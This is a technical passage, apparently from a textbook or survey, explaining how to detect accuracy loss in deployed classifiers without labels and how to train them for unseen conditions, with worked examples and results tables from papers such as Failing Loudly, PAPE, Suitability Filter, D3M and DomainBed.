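A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but on most detectors a threshold that strict would miss many more foreign inputs. The calculation also treats each input separately, whereas a worn sensor or a new machine speed usually affects thousands of inputs in a row. A test on a whole batch can detect a change too small to recognise in any one of them.

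## Detecting a fall in accuracy without labels, from 2018

A batch of inputs can reveal a change in confidence that is too small to detect reliably from a single input. Suppose a worn sensor lowers a classifier's confidence by a fifth of its usual standard deviation. If confidences are roughly Gaussian, a detector that scores one input at a time has an AUROC of only 0.56, because the old and new confidences overlap almost completely. The average of 400 confidences has a standard error of a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the same change moves that average by four standard errors.

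A two-sample test compares reference inputs, from conditions in which the classifier worked well, with a batch of recent inputs. It calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5 per cent will raise false alarms on about 5 per cent of batches whose distribution has not changed.

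### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on confidences

Two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, so they work poorly on raw images. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) therefore tests only the classifier's confidence, a single number per image that is available even to a user who cannot inspect the network.

Their method first stores the confidences for a set of reference images. In use, it converts each new confidence to the share of reference confidences below it. If nothing has changed, the converted values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any value v, between v and the share of the batch at or below v. For a batch of m inputs and a false-alarm rate α, the alarm threshold is approximately

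√(−0.5 ln(α/2) / m)

In a batch of ten inputs with converted values of 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.90, eight values are at or below 0.41. An unchanged classifier would have about 41 per cent of its values in that range, so the gap is 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39, the largest in the batch. The threshold for ten inputs at α = 5 per cent is 0.43, so the monitor does not raise an alarm. If 100 inputs had the same pattern, the gap would still be 0.39 but the threshold would be 0.14, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

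Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet networks on video frames and on photographs of ten kinds of animal that were not among the training classes. With batches of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the networks' confidences detected all of these sources every time. A simpler test, which raises an alarm when average confidence drops too low, never detected the bobcats and almost never detected the sheep. The networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary images. The most accurate of the five was also more confident than usual on random black and white pixels, which it always labelled "window screen". The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect such cases because it responds to any change in the distribution of confidences, including a rise.

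### Kernel tests and domain classifiers

Kernel tests compare all the features of an input at once. They use a similarity such as k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = (average similarity among old inputs) + (average similarity among new inputs) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

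If the average similarity is 0.6 among the old inputs, 0.6 among the new inputs and 0.5 between old and new, the statistic is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To check whether 0.2 is unusual, the test pools the old and new inputs, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the statistic.

A third approach trains a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It learns from half of the data and predicts which inputs in the other half are new. With 200 held-out inputs, guessing would get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of 7. Guessing would rarely get 117 right, so that score is evidence that the old and new inputs differ.

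In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, missing classes and deliberately misleading images, and varied the strength of each shift and the number of images it affected. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each test detected at a 5 per cent significance level.

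| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each softmax probability | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each pixel | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Kernel, image compressed to 32 numbers | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Kernel, all pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the classifier's ten softmax probabilities. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test had to reach a significance level of 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The method still performed about as well as the best kernel test, or better. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can therefore also serve as a shift detector. The domain classifier needed more data than the other methods because it has to learn the difference between the original and new data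 before it can test for it.

Shifts were also harder to detect when they affected a smaller share of the inputs. With 100 images, the best method detected 64 per cent of shifts that changed every image but only 25 per cent of those that changed one image in ten.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold at α = 1 per cent falls from 0.05 for a batch of 1,000 to 0.0016 for a batch of a million. A busy service will therefore get alarms for changes in confidence that have no practical effect.

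Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits in one of the field's most widely used datasets. The images that the domain classifier was most confident about included many sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set. They also trained a network on photographs of objects turned by 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on the same objects turned by 180 to 355 degrees. Their tests detected a large shift, but the network's accuracy did not fall.

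Some harmful shifts, however, are hard to detect. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) applied several tests to batches of 50 of these newer images. A test on the classifier's outputs, of the type that did best for Rabanser and colleagues, raised an alarm 12 per cent of the time, barely more than the 10 per cent expected with no shift.

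Research has therefore moved towards estimating accuracy itself, or testing whether it has fallen.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. It is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, meaning, for example, that answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But networks calibrated on their training distribution are often miscalibrated when the data shift.

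*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of validation inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs, and doesn't treat confidence as a probability. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 validation inputs wrong, and 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.72. If 230 of the next 1,000 inputs fall below 0.72, ATC estimates that accuracy has dropped from 90 to 77 per cent. The inputs below the threshold need not be the misclassified ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the share below the threshold and the error rate change together.

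ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and text collections with many kinds of shift. But Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every shift. A method can determine accuracy from unlabelled data only if its assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each class given the input.

Suppose strong vibration occurs in 10 per cent of recordings from healthy machines and 60 per cent of those from faulty ones, and a classifier reports a fault whenever vibration is strong. In training, the two kinds of machine are equally common, so 35 per cent of recordings show strong vibration, but in use this rises to 50 per cent. Under covariate shift, the probability of a fault at each level of vibration is the same as in training, and the error rate is 23 per cent. Under label shift, faulty machines now make up 80 per cent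 of the total, and the error rate is 34 per cent. The unlabelled recordings are the same in both cases, so the error rate cannot be determined from them alone.

Other methods estimate the error rate from how often separately trained networks disagree. Suppose 90 per cent of the networks classify a certain type of recording as "fault", and 90 per cent of such recordings do come from faulty machines. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a randomly picked network is wrong with the same probability. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate and can be measured without labels. However, Garg and colleagues point out that this kind of estimate also requires calibration on the new data. If every network has learned the same mistake, they all agree and the estimated error is zero.

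No single method of estimating accuracy without labels works best in every case. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many tests on synthetic data with covariate shift, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* reports that flagging inputs too far from the training data significantly improves accuracy estimates.

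### Recalibrating for the new data

PAPE, short for Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation, corrects the calibration for each new batch. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, developed it for classifiers with two classes and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Train a domain classifier to tell labelled reference data from the new batch, and convert its output into importance weights, as described earlier.
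2. Fit a curve that converts the monitored classifier's score into the probability of the positive class, using the reference labels with those weights.
3. Apply the curve to the new scores and average the resulting probabilities that each answer is right.

Suppose a classifier predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and gives some of them a score of 0.8. In the reference data, 20 per cent of this group are over 60. Of these older people, 60 per cent earn more than $50,000, compared with 85 per cent of the younger people. The score is correct for the group as a whole, since 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80 per cent. If 60 per cent of the group are over 60 in the new data, the true figure is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 85 = 70 per cent. Average confidence would still use 80 per cent, while PAPE's reweighted curve would give about 70.

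Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census records from 50 states. They trained five types of classifier on five tasks with data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated performance for groups of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Excluding unsuitable cases left 959 combinations of classifier and dataset, with 36,557 groups. The table shows the average estimation error, divided by the amount the measure normally varies between random samples of 2,000 people. F1 combines precision and recall.

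| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated confidence, no weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even someone who knew the exact long-run accuracy would score about 0.8, because accuracy in any group of 2,000 people varies by chance. PAPE therefore comes close to the best possible result, as do importance weighting and ordinary calibrated confidence. PAPE's advantage was largest where performance had changed a lot, which is when a monitor is most useful. ATC hardly improved on assuming no change, although it had done well on images. Its poor results on the other two measures are less surprising, because it was designed to estimate accuracy.

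PAPE gives an estimate but has no alarm rule of its own. For measures such as accuracy and F1, it can also give a confidence interval, and a user could raise an alarm when the whole interval is below an acceptable level. The false-alarm rate is then correct only if the recalibrated scores are correct. Białek and colleagues proved that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error on the new data, but measuring that calibration error requires labels. Like importance weighting, PAPE fails under concept shift and outside the support of the reference data. It also works best with few features, because the weights are harder to estimate with more features.

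For covariate shifts that affect only a few features, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.85 with linear models, compared with about 0.14 for earlier methods.

### The suitability filter

Most monitors raise an alarm only when the data suggest that a classifier has failed. With a small batch, they usually raise no alarm, whether or not it has failed. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, instead proposed a filter that labels a classifier suitable for a user's data only if there is good evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin m. Otherwise the filter returns "inconclusive".

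The filter uses 12 signals from the classifier's output, including confidence, entropy, energy and the gap between the two largest logits. A logistic regression fitted on separate labelled data uses these signals to estimate the probability that each answer is right, both for ordinary test data and for the user's unlabelled data. A non-inferiority test, borrowed from medical trials, then compares the average probability for the two datasets.

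For example, suppose the estimated accuracy is 90 per cent on test data and 89 per cent on the user's data. A margin of 3 points sets the minimum at 87 per cent, so the user's figure is 2 points above it. If the standard error of the difference is 1 point, the figure is two standard errors above the minimum, which is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the filter returns "suitable". If a smaller sample raises the standard error to 2.5 points, the filter returns "inconclusive".

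Pouget and colleagues tried the filter on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. They set the margin to zero, so any fall in accuracy made the classifier unsuitable. On satellite images from new years and regions, 91.9 per cent of the filter's decisions were right, and it wrongly marked 1.8 per cent of unsuitable cases as suitable. On cell images from new experiments, the figures were 97.5 and 3.1 per cent. Across nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. Its mistakes were on smaller differences in accuracy, where a wrong decision does less harm.

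A false positive here means approving a failing classifier; for other monitors, this would be a missed alarm. The filter limits the rate of such approvals to the chosen significance level if the estimated accuracies have no systematic error or the developer corrects for it. If a few labels show that the filter overestimates accuracy by 10 points on the user's data but is right on the test data, a margin of 5 points becomes 5 − 10 = −5. The estimated accuracy on the user's data must then be at least 5 points higher than the test estimate. Pouget and colleagues left out this correction in their experiments because the labels it needs are often unavailable, so the low error rates they measured on these collections are not guaranteed limits.

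### Disagreement within one network

D3M, a method Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2025, raises an alarm when plausible versions of a classifier disagree unusually often. The classifier's final layer outputs a Gaussian distribution for each logit instead of a single value. The average prediction is the classifier's answer, and random draws from the distributions provide alternative answers.

Before deployment, D3M takes many equal-sized random samples of held-out inputs. For each sample, it draws several sets of alternative answers, measures how often each set differs from the classifier's own answers, and records the highest rate. After deployment, it does the same for a batch of new inputs. If 90 per cent of the recorded rates were below 12 per cent, for example, a rate of 18 per cent on the new batch would raise an alarm. This cutoff gives a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent when the data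 have not changed. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the false-alarm rate is low for harmless shifts, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels.

D3M was tested on three datasets where accuracy is known to fall: heart disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1, and tissue images from a new hospital. The table gives the percentage of 50-input batches that triggered an alarm, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Detectron, an earlier method, retrains networks during monitoring to disagree on the new inputs while still agreeing on the training data.

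| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on classifier outputs | 46 | 12 | 87 |
| Domain classifier | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| Detectron | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |

Both disagreement methods did far better on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift was hard to see in the inputs. D3M was slightly worse than Detectron on two of the three collections, but it needs no retraining and no access to the training data, which matters if that data is medical records. Its results also varied a lot between runs. On heart disease, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, so a hospital that trained D3M once could get a monitor much worse than average.

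Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained a network on data from before 2018 and then monitored it in half-year periods. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups, performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the change.

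### Monitoring a continuous stream

If a monitor tests a new batch every day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of confidence intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. A monitor can therefore check the interval after every input without increasing its overall chance of a false alarm.

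In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas applied confidence sequences to a classifier's errors, but their method needs the correct label for each input. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error from the input. These second models typically explained only 10 to 26 per cent of the variation in error, so the monitor uses them only to flag inputs that probably have a high error. It sets the flagging threshold on labelled data so that less than 20 per cent of flags are wrong.

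Suppose that before deployment the estimator correctly flags 10 per cent of inputs as having a high error and wrongly flags another 2 per cent. After deployment, it flags 18 per cent in total. If wrong flags have not become more common, at least 16 per cent of inputs now have a high error. The monitor raises an alarm if the rise from 10 to 16 per cent exceeds the combined uncertainty of the estimates.

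The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that wrong flags have not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues checked this with the true labels and found that it held only about half the time. When it failed, the share of inputs with wrong flags had often risen by less than 1 percentage point, so the effect on false alarms was small in these tests.

On thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83 per cent of harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67 per cent, with 41 per cent of alarms false. Natural changes in census data across states and years were harder to detect. The monitor detected 48 per cent of the harmful ones, with about 2 per cent of alarms false, while the simpler version detected only 1 per cent. The shifts began at the 3,300th observation, and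 the monitor detected them, on average, at the 3,727th. Such a monitor's alarms are useful, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

### Two hospitals with new scanners

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared input tests with output confidence on a classifier that matches tissue images to written descriptions of tumours and normal tissue. Images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference. Guan and Zhou then drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, which used different scanners. They measured how far these batches differed from the reference, as a multiple of the normal variation between reference batches.

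| Measurement | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel statistic | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC for tumours | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The confidence measure is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it runs from 0 to 1. Every input test detected a large shift at both hospitals. The shift, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was about twice as large at the second hospital, where the classifier did slightly better than before. Confidence fell only at the first hospital, where the classifier's performance had collapsed.

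Guan and Zhou recommend using both kinds of signal. The input tests show that the images have changed, which can help an engineer trace the change to the new scanner, while confidence helps to indicate whether the change is harmful. This is sensible advice, but the evidence for confidence is limited. Although the study has 40 batches, all the batches from a hospital share one scanner and one way of staining tissue, so it contains only two independent shifts. Confidence can also rise when every answer is wrong, as it did in the networks that were more confident about bobcats than about their own classes.

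### Hidden changes and fresh labels

All of these methods can fail when the input omits an operating value that changes the correct class. The bearing classifier mistakes an inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm for an outer-race fault at 1,800 rpm. Its confidence stays at 99.5 per cent, and any other classifier trained at 1,800 rpm will probably make the same mistake. ATC counts such answers as correct. PAPE and the suitability filter estimate that they are very likely correct, because the classifier was correct on similar inputs in the labelled data. D3M's alternative answers come from the same features, which contain no information about the missing value.

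Amoukou and colleagues' monitor also misses these errors. Its false-alarm guarantee can still hold, because it limits only unnecessary alarms. A developer who tests a monitor only for false alarms would not find the problem.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, although a change in the population and a fault in the data can occur together. For example, a clinic might start treating older patients in the same month that a software update begins recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Importance weighting is suited to the first change but would treat the readings in pounds as coming from heavier patients.

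Labelling a random sample of new inputs works for any kind of shift, and a very small sample is enough to reveal a large failure. Suppose a classifier normally gets 5 per cent of inputs wrong, and an engineer labels 20 random inputs and investigates if the classifier got four or more wrong. The chance of a false alarm is 1.6 per cent. This check has a 77 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 25 per cent, and a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. Small changes require many more labels, roughly 400 to detect a rise from 5 to 8 per cent with 80 per cent probability and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

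Unlabelled data can help an engineer decide which inputs to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest choosing the ones a domain classifier rates most likely to be new. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the total sample was enough to approximate the new accuracy. But these inputs are not a random sample, so errors among them can overstate the overall error rate, and the method doesn't help when old and new inputs look the same. Labelling a random sample avoids both problems. If labels arrive regularly, Podkopaev and Ramdas's original method can monitor the true errors continuously, and its false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the type of shift.

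## Training classifiers for unseen conditions, from 2020

Labelled examples from a new condition can show that a classifier fails there, but by then the classifier is already in use. In domain generalisation, developers try to prevent such failures by training on data from several conditions, known as domains, so that the classifier will also work in a condition they never recorded. In 2020 three papers examined why this is difficult and how much special training methods help.

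### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the images by position instead of shape, so it did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the class.

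Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, because it works on test data from the training distribution but fails elsewhere. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all separate these stars from these moons, so nothing in the training images favors shape over the other two. Which feature the network uses then depends partly on its design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it would not have learned this shortcut.

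"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Suppose one hospital finds pneumonia in 40 per cent of its scans and another in 2 per cent, and each supplies half the data. A classifier that identifies only the hospital has an AUROC of 0.79 for pneumonia on the combined scans, but 0.5 within either hospital. Collecting more scans from the same two hospitals would not remove the shortcut.

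### Equal test scores

In the pneumonia data, the hospital helps to predict the label, so a classifier can improve its training accuracy by using it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described failures with a different cause, which they called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Often many rules do equally well on data like the training set, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the network learns.

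The bearing classifier can illustrate it. Suppose it receives the shaft speed s, in turns per second, as well as the repeat rate x, but all training recordings come from 1,800 rpm, where s = 30. Any boundary of the form

x = 135 + k(s − 30)

separates the two faults perfectly at that speed, whatever the value of k. At 1,200 rpm the boundary is at 135 − 10k, which has to lie between 71.7 and 108.3 Hz, so k must be between 2.67 and 6.33. The training data do not affect k at all, so it keeps whatever random value it had at the start.

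D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
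|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on some corrupted ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of ImageNet images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, which helps to explain why disagreement between networks can be used to detect images outside their training range.

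The same thing happened with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Their AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, and a statistical test indicated that the smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the difference. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but quite different calibration on the fifth.

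### A wider training range

The most direct remedy is to record more conditions. In the bearing example, the repeat rate of each fault is proportional to speed, so each fault's points lie on a straight line on a plot of x against s. If a straight boundary has a fault's points at 1,200 and 2,400 rpm on the same side, all the points between them are on that side too. A straight boundary that classifies both faults correctly at 1,200 and 2,400 rpm therefore also classifies them correctly at every speed in between, including 1,800 rpm.

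This argument fails outside the training range. Suppose a classifier is trained at 1,800 and 2,400 rpm. A straight boundary that passes through 150 Hz at 1,800 rpm and 180 Hz at 2,400 rpm makes no errors at those speeds. At 1,200 rpm, the same line is at 120 Hz, so the inner-race fault at 108.3 Hz falls on the wrong side. Deep networks can learn curved boundaries, so they lack the guarantee even inside the range.

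Developers who lack recordings from varied conditions can simulate the variation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, because a classifier cannot rely on a property that varies at random within each class. Randomly changing the colours in training images stops a cow classifier from relying on green grass. It would also remove the colour differences that a classifier needs to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, so developers have to know which properties are irrelevant to the task.

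Simulating a new machine speed is harder. In *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis*, Xia, Huang and colleagues (2025) blend recordings of the same fault made at different speeds, for example 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. Sometimes they extrapolate slightly, taking 110 per cent of one recording and subtracting 10 per cent of the other. Blending does not reproduce an intermediate speed. An outer-race fault has a spectral peak at about 72 Hz at 1,200 rpm and about 143 Hz at 2,400 rpm, so a blend has both peaks, while a real machine at 1,800 rpm would have one at 108 Hz. The blends still improved the method's average accuracy, which was 88.3 per cent with them and 82.3 per cent without.

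*Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Two networks alter a recording's amplitudes and phases to resemble those from another training condition, and the altered recordings are added to the training data. The method assumes that amplitudes mainly reflect the condition and that phases mainly reflect the class. This assumption is doubtful for bearings, because regular impacts produce amplitude peaks spaced at the rate the impacts repeat, and that rate identifies the fault.

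Unlabelled recordings can also widen the training range. Ren, Gan and Yu (2026), in *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis*, consider the case where only one condition has labels. A common approach trains the classifier on its own guesses for the other conditions, but these guesses are biased towards the labelled condition, and repeated training reinforces the errors. Their method adjusts the guesses for each condition to account for where its features lie relative to the known classes, and gives uncertain recordings partial weight instead of discarding them.

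### Aligning features

Other methods are designed to give the features the same distribution in every condition. They are based on the domain-adaptation bound, an upper limit on the error that falls as the divergence between conditions decreases. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features, and other methods reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between conditions.

DANN, or domain-adversarial training, uses a second network, the discriminator, that tries to identify the condition from the features. The feature layers learn to help the fault classifier and to mislead the discriminator, by minimising

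classification loss − λ × discriminator loss

while the discriminator minimises its own loss. If it can do no better than guess, the features contain little information about the condition that it can use.

Alignment can destroy the information that separates the classes. In the bearing example with repeat rate alone, on short spectra, the inputs are 108 and 162 Hz at 1,800 rpm, and 72 and 108 Hz at 1,200 rpm. The features at the two speeds can match only if 72 Hz, which comes from an outer-race fault, has the same features as 162 Hz, which comes from an inner-race fault. Perfect alignment therefore lowers the best possible accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent.

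Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, try to limit this damage by raising λ gradually. After a fraction p of training it is

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

which is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Their discriminator estimates the load as a number instead of choosing from a list of conditions, so the training data can include continuous changes of load.

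### Meta-learning

Meta-learning for domain generalisation, or MLDG, rehearses the move to a new condition during training. Each step has four parts:

1. Divide the training conditions into two groups, with losses L₁ and L₂.
2. Compute the weights that one ordinary training step on the first group would produce, Θ′ = Θ − α∇L₁(Θ).
3. Measure the loss of these trial weights on the second group, L₂(Θ′).
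4. Adjust the original weights Θ to reduce L₁(Θ) + γL₂(Θ′), where γ sets the importance of the second group.

When the step size α is small, L₂(Θ′) is approximately L₂(Θ) − α∇L₁(Θ)·∇L₂(Θ). The dot product of the two gradients is positive if a change that helps one group also helps the other. The method therefore favours rules that improve in both groups over rules that suit only one. It can learn only from differences that occur between the training conditions, so recordings at two speeds give it only one difference to learn from.

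### The operating value as an input

Alignment and meta-learning both try to find features that work without knowledge of the condition. A developer who can measure the condition can instead train a separate model for each one and use the measurement to choose between them. Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 200 studies in *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*. They recommend separate models when the conditions are few, known and well covered by data, and a single model for all conditions when there are many or some are unknown.

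A network that takes speed as an extra input falls between these options. It can share what it learns across speeds and still treat the same repeat rate differently at 1,200 and 1,800 rpm. This works only if speed varies in the training data, since otherwise the network has no basis for choosing k. Dividing by speed, as described earlier, builds in the right relation. Both methods need the speed measurement, which fault-diagnosis studies often discard because they assume it will be unavailable in practice.

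### Plain training in DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published results for more than thirty domain-generalisation methods, but they had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared test called DomainBed and used it to compare eight domain-generalisation methods with plain training, which pools the data from all training domains and minimises the average loss. They used seven image collections, left out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

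A developer also has to choose among the 20 settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the unseen domain for three ways of choosing. The last requires labels from that domain, which a developer does not have in practice. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen on a held-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
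|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, no special method beat plain training by as much as one point on average. Their plain training also beat the best published results on the four collections where they made that comparison, probably because they used a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They do not claim that the special methods can never help.

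The choice of settings mattered greatly on Colored MNIST, a dataset in which a digit's colour helps to predict its label but the relation changes between domains. When the researchers chose settings using the test domain, IRM reached 70.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.5 per cent for plain training. When they used the training domains instead, both scored about 52 per cent. IRM could avoid relying on colour, but the training data did not show which settings would make it do so.

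*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers an explanation for the weak results. A classifier's error in a new domain is its training error plus the gap between the two errors. Most methods designed for unseen domains add a penalty meant to shrink the gap, but the penalty can raise the training error. If it cuts the gap from 15 to 10 points and raises the training error from 5% to 12%, the error in the new domain rises from 20% to 22%. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training loss, and reports evidence that existing methods sacrifice too much training accuracy.

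### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

DomainBed also supports the broader finding that techniques which improve accuracy on familiar data usually improve it on unfamiliar data too. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested fit this pattern. BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ImageNet and by 26 on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which larger networks and more data raised both kinds of accuracy.

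The pattern holds across very different networks but can disappear among similar ones. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.22, which was not clearly different from zero. In a genetic example, 1,000 linear models predicted eye pressure about equally well for British patients, and their ranking on those patients had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on other patients. A developer can therefore expect a much better classifier to do better under a shift, but ordinary test scores are not a reliable way to choose between two near-equal ones.

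Strong shortcuts can reverse the pattern. Suppose a digit's shape predicts its label 75 per cent of the time everywhere, while its colour predicts it 85 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent in use. A classifier that relies more on colour will then score higher on test data from the training conditions but perform worse in use.

### A gearbox between two speeds

Machines are useful for studying these methods because an engineer can set the operating value exactly. In *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on vibration data from a gearbox running at steady speeds of 1,500 and 2,000 rpm under a fixed load of 20 newton metres (Nm). The network had to distinguish between a healthy gearbox and three faults. Each input covered 80 milliseconds, or two to three turns of the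 motor, and contained vibration from six channels. The data set also recorded speed and load, but the researchers left these out of the input.

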